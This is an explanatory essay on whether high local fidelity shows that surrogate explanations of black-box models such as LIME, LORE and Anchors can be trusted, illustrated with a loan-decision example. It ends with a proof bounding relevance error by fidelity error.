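# Does high fidelity on neighbouring samples show that an explanation of a black-box model can be trusted?

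## How local surrogate explanations work and how their fidelity is scored

A local surrogate explanation is an account of a single decision by a complex predictive model. Software feeds the model many inputs similar to the case in question, records the outputs, and fits a much simpler model to them, usually a short weighted list of features or an if-then rule. A person can read the simple model, and its terms serve as the reasons for the decision. Many tools also report local fidelity, which is how closely the simple model's outputs match the complex model's on those similar inputs.

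Suppose a bank's scoring model recommends refusing a loan application. The loan officer sees three reasons (a high debt ratio, a short credit history and a recent change of job) and the line "local fidelity 0.95". The officer can send the refusal, overrule it, or ask the applicant for more documents. The 0.95 might be grounds for believing that the three reasons are the real ones or that the refusal is sound, or it may support something much narrower. To tell which, the officer needs to know which outputs the software compared and on which inputs.

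### Fitting a short formula around one case

The bank's scoring model is a black box because the explaining software can query its outputs but does not use its inner workings. The application is the explanation target, the single input whose prediction needs explaining. The surrogate is the simple model that imitates the black box near that target.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any model one can query. LIME first rewrites the input being explained as a string of ones and zeros that represent features a person can recognise. Each digit marks the presence of one word in a text, or of one patch of similar pixels in a photograph. For a table such as a loan application, the lime software package sorts each numerical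 column into quartiles by default, and the digit is 1 when a value falls in the same quartile as the applicant's. The black box itself may use a different representation, such as the numerical codes that language software assigns to words.

LIME next makes perturbations, which are artificial inputs created by altering the target. For a text, it keeps a random number of randomly chosen words. For a table, the package draws a new value for every column. It draws numbers from a bell curve with the mean and spread of the training data, and categories as often as they appear in that data. It makes 5,000 such rows by default. The black box then processes every perturbation, and the surrogate is trained to imitate its outputs.

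LIME weights each perturbation by its similarity to the applicant, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the perturbation's distance from the applicant and σ is a width that sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A perturbation identical to the applicant has weight 1. At distance σ the weight is about 0.37, and at twice that distance about 0.02. Distant perturbations stay in the sample but have little effect on the result.

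Write f for the black box, g for the surrogate, z for a perturbation, z′ for the same perturbation in ones and zeros, and π(z) for its weight. LIME looks for the surrogate that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over all the perturbations. It grows when the two models disagree, and fastest when they disagree close to the target. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. In the linear version of LIME, the penalty is zero for any formula with up to K features and infinite for anything longer. Finding the exact minimum under this limit is impractical, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose K features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then compute the weights of those features by least squares. The package's defaults are slightly different, with ten features and ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without removing them.

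The explanation consists of a handful of coefficients. Suppose the officer's explanation gives a coefficient of −0.21 to the applicant's debt ratio being in the top quartile. In the surrogate, moving the applicant to another quartile and changing nothing else would raise the predicted probability of approval by 0.21. The same holds for the black box only to the extent that the surrogate agrees with it, which is why a fidelity score is needed.

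Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, give a small example of how coefficients combine. A model assigns an applicant an interest rate of 8%. Their encoding marks a condition +1 when the applicant meets it and −1 otherwise. The coefficient for a debt ratio of at most 30% is −0.03, and the applicant meets that condition, so it contributes −3 percentage points. The coefficient for a credit history of at least ten years is −0.11, and the applicant fails that one, so it contributes +11. The applicant learns that the low debt helped and that the short history cost more than the debt saved. (The parts add up to exactly 8% because the method requires anchoring, meaning that the surrogate must reproduce the black box's output at the target. LIME has no such requirement.)

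### Explanations in the form of rules

Other methods return a rule instead of a list of weights. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) proposes LORE, which builds its neighbours with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts from copies of the target, swaps and mutates their feature values over ten generations, and keeps the versions that stay close to the target and receive the required decision from the black box. It runs once for neighbours with the same decision as the target and once for neighbours with the opposite decision, which balances the merged sample. LORE then grows a decision tree on this sample. The branch that the target follows gives the rule. Among the branches that lead to the other decision, those on which the target fails the fewest conditions give counterfactual rules, which describe changes that would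 reverse the outcome.

In one of their examples, a 22-year-old without a job or a car asks for a loan of 10,000. The rule denies the loan to anyone aged 25 or under who has no job and asks for more than 5,000. One counterfactual grants the loan to someone over 25 who asks for 5,000 or less, and another grants it to someone with a clerk's job and a car. An applicant can act on the second more easily than on the first.

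Ribeiro and colleagues later developed Anchors, which returns a single rule instead of a formula. It searches for the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision clears a threshold. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule for which the black box gives the same decision as it gave the target. Koriche and colleagues describe a loan rule of this type that applies to applicants with an income of at least 65,000 and a debt ratio of at most 30%. If 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions would receive a different decision, the precision is 98%. Precision serves the same purpose as LIME's fidelity score, but it covers only the inputs that satisfy the rule, while LIME's score covers the whole neighbourhood. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), by the team behind LORE, argued that people find rules easier to follow than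 LIME's weights. That may well be right, but how easy a rule is to read doesn't affect whether it matches the black box.

Most of these methods have the same basic structure. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) reduces LIME, LORE and several related methods to four steps: sample a neighbourhood, label the samples with the black box, optionally weight them, and fit an interpretable model. The methods differ mainly in how they sample and weight.

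### Three ways to put a number on agreement

The surrogate and the black box both produce outputs for any input, so one can compare those outputs directly. Three scores are common, and they measure different things.

Mean squared error is the average of (f(z) − g(z))² over the inputs, so lower is better. R squared is 1 minus the surrogate's total squared error divided by the total squared error of always guessing the black box's mean output. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a surrogate only as accurate as the constant guess, and negative, with no lower limit, for a worse one. The lime package returns R squared, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) also use it to measure fidelity in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*. Label agreement counts how often the two models' outputs fall on the same side of a threshold and ignores the size of those outputs.

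Take five neighbours of the loan applicant, with outputs that stand for the probability of approval.

| Neighbour | Black box | Surrogate | Difference | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.0100 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.0025 |

The squared differences add up to 0.02, so the mean squared error is 0.004. The black box's mean output is 0.56, and its squared deviations from that mean add up to 0.372. R squared is therefore 1 − 0.02/0.372, or about 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, both models approve A, B and C and refuse D and E, so label agreement is 100%.

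All three scores are good here, but one can be bad while the other two stay good. If the five differences stay the same but the black box's outputs are nearly flat, at 0.60, 0.58, 0.56, 0.54 and 0.52, the surrogate's outputs become 0.55, 0.53, 0.51, 0.64 and 0.57. The mean squared error is still 0.004, and label agreement is still 100% because every output is above 0.5. But R squared is −4, because a constant guess of 0.56 would have a fifth of the surrogate's mean squared error. The surrogate also fails to show that the black box's output falls steadily from the first neighbour to the last, which is the one thing an explanation should get right here.

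Label agreement also depends only on which side of the threshold the two outputs fall, so 0.51 and 0.49 count as a disagreement while 0.51 and 0.99 count as a match. This may suit an officer who cares only about whether to approve or refuse, but it is close to useless for an applicant who wants to know how far they are from approval.

The score also depends on how the neighbours are weighted. If neighbours A to E carry weights of 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the weighted mean squared error is about 0.003 instead of 0.004, because the worst mismatch falls on a neighbour with little weight. Papers also use different measures. Guidotti and colleagues score label agreement with the F1 measure, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Koriche and colleagues take a quarter of the squared difference, which equals the rate of disagreement when labels are coded −1 and +1. If the officer's screen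 shows only "0.95", the score could be any of these.

### Which inputs the score covers

A fidelity score is the surrogate's average agreement with the black-box model over a distribution of inputs. The fitting distribution supplies the inputs used to fit the surrogate, and the evaluation distribution supplies the inputs on which the software scores agreement. Local fidelity has a definite meaning only if the evaluation distribution is stated.

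The inputs used to score a surrogate are commonly the same ones used to fit it. Ribeiro and colleagues propose estimating the quality of an explanation on the perturbations that produced it and showing the estimate to the user. In the lime package, the function that returns R squared receives only the perturbed rows on which it fits the surrogate. LORE's main "fidelity" measure also compares the decision tree with the black box on the instances used to train the tree.

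A high score can result from overfitting. A linear formula with four coefficients and a constant can pass exactly through almost any five points, so a surrogate of that size would score a perfect 1 on the five neighbours above, however the black box behaved between them. Scoring the surrogate on fresh perturbations from the same distribution addresses this problem. How much the score changes depends on the number of samples relative to the length of the formula, and at the sizes ordinarily used it seems to change very little. Koriche and colleagues fitted five-coefficient surrogates to 5,000 samples each, for neural networks trained on 16 tabular datasets, using LIME and two methods of their own. In all 48 comparisons, the average error on fresh samples stayed within 0.005 of the average error on the fitting samples. The largest gap appeared on a dataset where the error was about 0.2. With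 thousands of samples and a handful of coefficients, an officer has little reason to fear that the score is due to the particular samples drawn.

Drawing fresh samples from the same generator doesn't help if the generator produces the wrong inputs. The officer presumably cares about real applicants who resemble this one, but a table explainer that draws every column separately will also produce a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history. The same surrogate can score differently on recent applications than on such composites, and each score is correct for the inputs it was computed on.

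The same method can sample from different distributions. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, describe LIME as sampling from a bell curve centred on the target. The lime package has a setting that does this for numerical columns, but by default it centres the curve on the mean of the training data and gives samples near the applicant more weight in the fit. Two banks that both report "LIME fidelity" may therefore be averaging over different populations.

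Koriche and colleagues fully specify the distribution from which they sample neighbours. They code each input as a list of +1s and −1s and flip each entry independently with the same probability. A single parameter sets this probability, which is about 27% at the setting they use most. Their median dataset has 44 entries per input, so a typical neighbour differs from the target in about a dozen of them. Readers can therefore judge whether the neighbours are local enough, but most reported scores come with too little detail for that.

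Fidelity can also be scored on a narrower population than the neighbourhood, even on a single point. Guidotti and colleagues reported several such scores for LORE in 2018, using a German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants and averaging over several types of black box. The surrogate tree's F1 score was 0.988 on its own training instances and 0.920 on the instances that fell under the extracted rule. At the explained applicant itself, the tree gave the same decision as the black box in 92.5% of cases, so for roughly one applicant in thirteen the two gave opposite decisions. An officer who sees only the neighbourhood average cannot detect this disagreement. Anyone who uses the lime package can check for it, because the package's fitting function returns the surrogate's output at the target alongside the score. More recent anchored methods rule it out by construction.

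A fidelity score can also rise without the explanation improving. Poyiadzi and colleagues, in their work on surrogate explanations in general, describe a trade-off between fidelity, complexity and coverage (the size of the region that the surrogate describes). A longer formula usually matches the model better, and so does a formula for a smaller region. A surrogate can match almost any model accurately over a tiny region, but it is then useful to almost nobody. A fidelity of 0.95 with three features over a wide band of applicants is therefore a much stronger result than 0.95 with ten features over a very narrow one.

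### Three claims behind the word "trustworthy"

Even if the officer knows that the score is R squared, computed on fresh samples from a stated distribution, they may still take "trustworthy explanation" to mean any of three things.

Saying that an explanation can be trusted may mean that the surrogate and the black box produce nearly the same outputs on inputs like those tested. A fidelity score measures exactly this, and the only open issues are which score and which inputs to use, as discussed above. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos have this claim in mind when they write that high fidelity indicates a "trustworthy representation of the model's local behavior".

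An explanation is usually called faithful if it correctly states what the black box relied on. But the literature also uses "faithful" for agreement of outputs. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to be "locally faithful", meaning that it corresponds to how the model behaves near the target. It is better to keep "fidelity" for matching outputs and "faithfulness" for correctly naming what the model used, because an explanation can have the first without the second. If age and years at the current address rise and fall together in the samples, a surrogate can match the black box well while attributing its output to the address when it used age. The readable vocabulary also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no list of present and absent patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

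The third possible meaning is that the explanation helps the decision maker, the person who acts on it, to decide well. This depends on the person and the decision as much as on the explanation. Poyiadzi and colleagues, in the paper on explanation objectives, give the example of a credit refusal. The customer may want to know what separates them from similar applicants who were successful, while a regulator looking at the same model may want signs of discrimination. An explanation can match the model's outputs perfectly and still serve only one of them. The loan officer, in turn, needs to spot refusals that the bank should not send.

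People easily confuse these claims with each other, and then with a claim about the model itself. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) explain neural networks for power-grid faults and building energy use with LIME and with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. They report nearly perfect fidelity and stability (how little an explanation changes when its sampling or the input changes slightly), and conclude that this "makes the model very reliable". High fidelity and stability cannot make a model reliable, because an explanation that matches the model almost perfectly also reproduces its errors. Their energy model reached an R squared of only 0.67 against the real data, which leaves a third of the variation unaccounted for.

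The fidelity calculation compares the surrogate's predictions with the black box's, not with actual outcomes, so the officer's 0.95 doesn't take any repayment records into account. If the bank's model wrongly refuses people who have recently changed jobs, a high-fidelity surrogate will reproduce those refusals and list the change of job among the reasons.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME explanations to expose classifiers that should not be trusted. They trained one to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts, and it scored 94% on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and are unrelated to either view. The same classifier scored only 57.3% on a separate collection of web pages about religion. In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad image classifier on pictures in which every wolf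 stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to predict "wolf" whenever a picture contained snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier before seeing explanations, and three did afterwards. The explanations were useful because they accurately reflected a flawed model.

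## The case that high local fidelity is a good reason to trust an explanation

Many researchers generalise from cases like the wolf experiment. They hold that readers have good reason to trust a surrogate that agrees closely with the black box near the explanation target. Much of the view's appeal is practical, since anyone who can query a model can measure fidelity. The argument for the view is also hard to dispute, within limits.

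### Why an explanation must at least match the model nearby

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that local fidelity is necessary for an explanation to be meaningful. They concede that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful without describing the whole model, but say it "must at least be locally faithful". Suppose the officer's explanation gives −0.21 to a debt ratio in the top quartile, but the output of the bank's model barely changes when the ratio does. The explanation is then wrong about this applicant, however sensible it sounds. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of medical systems, makes the same argument when it calls fidelity "crucial for trust" because low-fidelity explanations do not reflect the model's true behaviour.

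*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) gives an example of such a failure. An image classifier labelled a photograph "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability, and LIME gave the two most important patches weights of 0.4 and 0.3. With everything hidden except the first patch, the classifier still gave the label 77%. Uncovering the second patch raised this to 81%, a gain of 4 percentage points, although its weight implied a gain of 30. Comparing outputs exposed this error, which would have led someone who relied on the weight to badly misjudge the classifier.

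The comparison needs no access to the model's internals, so it works equally well on a neural network, a random forest or a vendor's scoring service. It can also come out badly, unlike a reader's impression that an explanation sounds right. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) recounts a finding that some explanation methods gave reassuring results even for untrained models. An explanation that looks equally good for a trained and an untrained model cannot match both, unless the two behave alike. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), which audits explanations of retinal photographs, uses fidelity for this purpose: it treats a high score as evidence that an explanation is a reliable approximation and not merely a plausible one. The chapter *LIME* in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning lists the fidelity measure among the method's strengths, because it "gives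 us a good idea of how reliable the interpretable model is" near the target. (The same chapter recommends using LIME only with great care, mainly because nobody has a good way to choose the neighbourhood.)

None of this would help much if simple surrogates could never match complex models. The defenders' answer is that a complicated model is often simple close to one point. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction for general readers, call this the key intuition behind their method. For smooth models it has a mathematical basis. Near an input x, the output follows

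f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + s · h

where h is the change in the input and s lists the model's slopes at x. The error of this straight-line formula shrinks with the square of h, so halving the size of the neighbourhood cuts the error to about a quarter. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, has steps in place of slopes, and the formula gives no such guarantee for it. Ribeiro and colleagues also admit that a model may be so irregular, even locally, that no faithful linear explanation exists. On their view the fidelity estimate is how the user finds out.

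### What the original LIME experiments tested

In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues backed the argument with experiments, first testing LIME on models where they could see which words each prediction used. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions to tell positive from negative reviews, using 1,600 reviews of books and, separately, 1,600 of DVDs. They limited each model to at most ten words for any one review. LIME then listed ten words for each of 400 test reviews without using the model's internals. On average it recovered more than 90% of the words the model had used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A rival method that removed words one at a time did poorly on the decision trees, because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged.

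This test is the paper's best evidence of faithfulness because it checks the explanations against what the models relied on. But the models were small enough for a person to read, and Ribeiro and colleagues measured recall for LIME as a whole, without comparing explanations with high and low fidelity scores. The result supports the method but does not show how much an individual score adds.

Next they tested whether explanations help users decide which predictions to trust, using a program to simulate the users. They marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words from the review changed the black box's answer. The simulated user, which had only the explanation, removed the untrustworthy words listed there and distrusted the prediction if the surrogate's answer changed. Across four kinds of black box and both sets of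 reviews, LIME's F1 scores ranged from 91.8 to 96.7 out of 100. A method that approximates the whole model at once scored between 81.7 and 94.3. Lists of ten random words scored below 15, but that baseline was bound to do badly because its simulated user distrusted any prediction whose list contained an untrustworthy word, and only about 6% of random ten-word lists contain none.

This experiment is close to a fidelity test, because deleting words determines both the correct answer and the simulated user's answer, and LIME also makes its neighbours by deleting words. A surrogate that matches the black box on those neighbours should therefore do well. The experiment does show that such a surrogate can predict how a model's output will change when words are deleted, which is useful.

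In another simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues had simulated users choose between two models. They added ten artificial features that were linked to the correct label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then built pairs of random forests whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. The simulated users picked the forest with higher test accuracy more often with LIME than with the word-removal method.

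People recruited online faced a similar choice with the newsgroup classifier. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many misleading features, was less accurate on held-out posts (88.6% against 94.0%) but more accurate on the separate web pages (69.0% against 57.3%). Groups of 100 participants were good at picking the second version from explanations. They did best with LIME, though the word-removal method also worked well. Other recruits improved the first version by deleting words that looked irrelevant in its explanations, taking an average of 3.6 minutes a round.

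In the wolf study, which belongs to the same series, Ribeiro and colleagues trained the bad classifier on only 20 hand-picked photographs and asked the 27 students how they thought it told the animals apart. Twelve students mentioned the snow or the background before seeing explanations, and 25 did afterwards. The sample was small. Every student also saw the pictures without explanations first, so some of the change may come from looking at the same ten pictures twice, but it is hard to believe that all of it does.

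The wolf and newsgroup classifiers both relied on crude cues, and a short list of weights works best for classifiers like that. Ribeiro and colleagues also did not vary fidelity in any of these experiments to see whether people made better judgements when it was higher. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) came closer to testing this. It trained black boxes so that their explanations gained in both fidelity and stability, and its user study found those explanations more useful. Because the two properties rose together, the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from fidelity.

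### The same view in 2026

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos wrote in March 2026 that high fidelity marks a trustworthy representation of local behaviour. They applied that standard to LIME, explaining neural networks trained on eight tabular datasets. On California house prices, LIME's usual linear surrogate reached an R squared of only 0.297, while their replacement, a decision tree with softened splits that they tune like a neural network, reached 0.960. The replacement scored only 0.518 on wines and 0.577 on handwritten digits, and on house prices in Ames, Iowa, it did worse than the linear surrogate, with 0.713 against 0.865. The standard can therefore count against a method its own supporters propose, which is a good reason to take it seriously.

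In their energy study of July 2026, Nanduri and colleagues take a high local R squared to mean that LIME's coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. They call fidelity and stability "reliability metrics" and pass both to a language model, which writes a short summary for non-technical readers. They also report that LIME does not work well on their building-energy model, because energy use depends on building type in a very non-linear way. Their perfect fidelity score of 1.00 for fault detection is for SHAP. It measures whether the shares that SHAP assigns to the features add up to the model's output at the explained input. SHAP's design all but guarantees that they do, so the score gives little reason to trust the explanation.

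In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that fidelity ensures an explanation "faithfully represents the model's decision-making process" near the target. This claim is about faithfulness, which the fidelity score does not measure.

### Raising fidelity with splines and closer samples

If fidelity makes an explanation trustworthy, researchers should try to raise it by choosing better neighbours, fitting a more flexible surrogate, or both. Khadka and colleagues choose better neighbours by pushing each one just across the black box's decision boundary and then just back again, and they fit a simple formula to the resulting pairs. Over 18 neural networks, their best version, which uses the network's internal gradients to find the boundary, averaged an R squared of 0.906, against 0.502 for LIME. A version that only queries the model averaged 0.831. Sokol and Flach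 change the surrogate instead, and show that a shallow tree can match the black box perfectly under certain conditions.

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, do both. Where LIME gives distant points little weight, they use N-ball sampling, which draws most of the points nearby in the first place. For each neighbour, the software picks a random direction from the target and then a random distance r, using the cumulative distribution

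F(r) = ∫₀ʳ K(s) sⁿ⁻¹ ds / ∫₀ᴿ K(s) sⁿ⁻¹ ds

K(s) is the weight that a LIME-style kernel gives to a point at distance s, n is the number of features, and R is the largest distance allowed. The factor sⁿ⁻¹ accounts for there being more space at larger distances. With the bell-shaped kernel used here, the sampling amounts to shifting every feature by a random amount with standard deviation σ, the kernel width, and discarding points farther away than R.

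The surrogate is a set of multivariate adaptive regression splines, which are straight lines joined at bends. Each bend comes from a hinge term such as max(0, debt ratio − 30), which is zero up to a debt ratio of 30% and rises steadily after that. A spline surrogate for the loan applicant might be

approval = 0.80 − 0.02 · max(0, debt ratio − 30)

This gives 0.80 at a debt ratio of 20% and 0.60 at 40%. A single straight line would spread the fall over the whole range and be wrong at both ends.

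Shrestha and colleagues tested the method on five datasets (wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver patients), with three black boxes and six kernel widths. For each explanation, they drew 50,000 fresh synthetic neighbours and computed the root mean squared error between the black box's probabilities and the surrogate's. The method reduced this error by an average of 32% compared with LEMON, an earlier method that uses N-ball sampling with a linear surrogate, so the 32% is roughly what the splines contribute. Compared with LIME, LEMON had 47% less error and the spline method had 64.8% less. Here are the results for the credit data at the narrowest width and at LIME's default width, which is about 2.9 for this dataset.

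| Black box | Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | Splines with N-ball sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Naive Bayes | default | 0.405 | 0.237 | 0.196 |
| Random forest | 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| Random forest | default | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 |
| Neural network | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Neural network | default | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |

Even LIME's linear surrogate does well in the narrow rows, which supports the intuition that models are simpler over small regions. The last row shows that a relative improvement can mean little. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their variance cannot exceed 0.25, and an error of 0.308 means an average R squared of at most 0.62. LIME's error of 0.650 is worse than that of always guessing the black box's mean output. LIME was at some disadvantage, because the test points come from the distribution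 on which the other two methods fit their surrogates.

No people took part in these tests, so Shrestha and colleagues' claim that splines are about as easy to interpret as linear formulas is untested. It seems optimistic once a formula has several bends and interactions between features. The numbers they propose to show also don't match the surrogate they score, because they take each hinge term's coefficient as its contribution even when the term is zero for the person in question. An applicant with a debt ratio of 20% would see −0.02 listed for the debt ratio, although in the surrogate above that term takes nothing off the applicant's score and a small change in debt would make no difference. A 32% reduction in error shows that the new formula imitates the black box better, but not that a loan officer would understand the decision better.

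### From "wrong if low" to "right if high"

According to the argument from necessity, a correct explanation will have high fidelity. But an explanation with high fidelity isn't necessarily correct. It may still be reasonable to infer that it is, just as a positive medical test is evidence of a disease. This evidence is weaker the more often wrong explanations also have high fidelity.

Suppose that half of the explanations a bank's software produces are right, and that 95% of the right ones score above 0.9 for local fidelity. If 10% of the wrong ones also score above 0.9, an explanation with such a score has about a 90% chance of being right. If 60% of the wrong ones do, the chance is only 61%. The argument from necessity supports the 95% figure but doesn't help estimate the share of wrong explanations that score above 0.9, which the LIME experiments did not measure either.

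Wrong explanations can certainly have high fidelity. Features often rise and fall together, so a surrogate can credit the wrong one and still match the black box. The same can happen when the black box's output hardly varies among the neighbours. Khadka and colleagues illustrate this with a target far from the decision boundary. Their surrogate classifies every neighbour as the black box does, but its own boundary runs in the wrong direction.

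The spline results appear to contain a numerical version of the same problem. For the naive Bayes model of breast cancer, the method's error was 0.179 at a width of 1.0 and 0.001 at the default width of about 4.2. A model does not usually become easier to imitate over a larger region. This one probably gives nearly the same output at almost all of the distant points, so a constant would have scored about as well. Measuring fidelity with R squared avoids this problem.

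An explanation with low fidelity can still name the right features. Suppose a model approves an application whenever the debt ratio is below a cutoff and ignores everything else. If the neighbours' debt ratios are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff, the best straight line has an R squared of only 0.75, because a line cannot reproduce a sudden step. The explanation still names the one feature that the model uses. Something similar happened with Ribeiro and colleagues' decision trees. A linear formula generally cannot match a tree exactly, but LIME still found over 90% of the words. The argument from necessity therefore applies strictly to the sizes of the coefficients and more loosely to the list of reasons.

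### The reply that explanations only describe behaviour

Defenders have a good answer to the objection that an explanation can have high fidelity and still give the wrong reasons. They can say that a surrogate explanation is meant to describe what the model does with inputs like this one, not how it works inside. Agreement between the surrogate's outputs and the model's is the right evidence for that description.

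*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) defends a weak version of this position, that such explanations give a grasp of the model as a whole under certain conditions. It rejects the stronger claim that they explain why the model produces its outputs. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares surrogates to idealised scientific models, which contain known falsehoods but still help people understand the world. It adds the condition that users must know where the simplified account departs from the truth.

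Measuring fidelity is the natural way to meet that condition, but a single average shows how large the departures are, not where they occur. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which a surrogate agreed with the black box markedly less well near the target than across the neighbourhood as a whole. Most of the sampled points lay farther out, where agreement was better, and they dominated the average. The paper recommends keeping the average and also checking fidelity at the target and in any other region that matters for the intended use.

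The reply therefore keeps the inference sound by narrowing its conclusion. A high score on suitable neighbours lets the loan officer say that the model's approval probability tends to be about 0.21 lower for applicants like this one when their debt ratio is in the top quartile. The officer would need the strong reading to write in the refusal letter that the model turned the applicant down because of the debt ratio.

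## The case that fidelity is reliable when certain conditions hold

A refusal letter that gives the debt ratio as the reason implies that the bank would refuse most other applicants in the same position. Average agreement between a surrogate and the model does not establish that. On a middle view, a fidelity score can support such a claim, but only if the surrogate and the neighbourhood meet certain conditions. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) prove that, under conditions they specify, a low fidelity error limits how often the model decides differently about people who match on the stated reasons.

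### How the model treats applicants who match

Koriche and colleagues give the example of an applicant whom a bank's model approves despite a credit history shorter than ten years. A complete justification would list enough facts to guarantee approval whatever else the file contained. It might need six: account age, citizenship, income, debt ratio, credit history and time in the job. They cite psychological research suggesting that people can handle only four or five interacting conditions at once, so they limit the list to a feature budget of k items and accept some exceptions. With k = 2, the list might be the income and debt conditions of the loan rule described earlier, which had a precision of 98%. The relevance error is the share of matching applicants whom the model decides differently, in this case 2%, or 0.02.

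A user has good reason to want this number to be low. At 0.02, the model would refuse only one in fifty applicants in the same income and debt bands as the person it approved, so income and debt ratio almost determine the decision. At 0.40, it would refuse two in five, so the explanation would have left out whatever separates them from the approved applicant.

Other researchers use the same measure. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) require that a random input matching on the listed features receive the same output with at least a chosen probability. In *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) looked for short lists of features that determine a classifier's output with minimal error. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2025) switched to weighted formulas in *Probabilistic Explanations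 for Regression Models* to explain numerical outputs such as interest rates. The 2026 framework covers both classifiers and models with numerical outputs.

A weighted formula needs a more careful definition of "matching". Write x for the explanation target, f(x) for the black box's output there, and w for the surrogate's coefficients. The surrogate's output at an input z is w · z, the sum of each coefficient times the corresponding +1 or −1. An input matches the target if the surrogate gives both the same output:

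relevance error = average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over neighbours z with w · z = w · x

For yes-or-no decisions coded +1 and −1, the relevance error is again the share of matching applicants for whom the model gives a different decision. For numerical outputs scaled to run from −1 to 1, its square root is the typical gap between outputs as a fraction of the full range.

Any input that agrees with the target on every feature in the formula is a match. Other inputs can match too, because the effects of different features can cancel out. If low debt and long credit history carry equal weights, the surrogate gives the same output to someone with low debt and a short history as to someone with high debt and a long one, so the two match even though they differ on both features.

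### Equal fidelity with unequal relevance

Fidelity error uses the same squared difference, but it compares the surrogate with the black box and covers the whole neighbourhood:

fidelity error = average of ¼(w · z − f(z))² over all neighbours z

A small invented example shows how much the two errors can differ. Suppose a model approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: high income, low debt and long credit history. It approves an applicant who has a high income and low debt but a short credit history. Suppose also that all eight combinations of met and unmet conditions are equally common in the applicant's neighbourhood.

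One surrogate gives income and debt a coefficient of ½ each, and another gives ½ each to income and history. Each matches the model perfectly when a person meets both of its conditions or neither, and outputs 0 when the person meets only one. Both have a fidelity error of 0.125, so fidelity alone gives no basis for choosing between them.

The income-and-debt surrogate has a relevance error of 0, because the model approves everyone with high income and low debt. The income-and-history surrogate outputs 0 for this applicant, who meets one of its conditions and fails the other. Among the people it treats as equivalent, the decision depends entirely on debt. The model refuses half of them, so this surrogate's relevance error is 0.5.

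Anchoring requires w · x = f(x), so the surrogate must output 1 for this applicant, as the model does. Of the two surrogates, only the income-and-debt one does this. Adding 1 to all the outputs of the income-and-history surrogate would make it meet the requirement too, but its fidelity error would then triple to 0.375 and no fitting procedure would select it.

The income-and-history surrogate correctly shows that the short history counted against the applicant, but it poorly explains why the model approved the application.

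### The bound and its proof

The bound relies on the independent flips with which Koriche and colleagues make their neighbours. The concentration parameter σ sets how rare the flips are: each entry keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), which is 50% at σ = 0 and about 73% at σ = 1. For any anchored surrogate with at most k nonzero coefficients,

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

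The proof takes three steps.

1. On every matching neighbour, the surrogate outputs w · x by definition. Anchoring makes this equal to f(x). The surrogate's squared error on such a neighbour, ¼(w · z − f(z))², is therefore the same number as ¼(f(x) − f(z))². So the relevance error is the surrogate's average error on the matching neighbours.

2. The fidelity error averages over all neighbours, and squared errors are never negative. If the matching neighbours make up a share P of the neighbourhood, they alone contribute P times the relevance error. The fidelity error must be at least that large, so the relevance error is at most the fidelity error divided by P.

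3. A neighbour that keeps the target's value on all k features is certain to match. Because the flips are independent, the probability of this is 1/(1 + e^(−σ)) multiplied by itself k times. P is at least that large, and dividing by it gives the bound.

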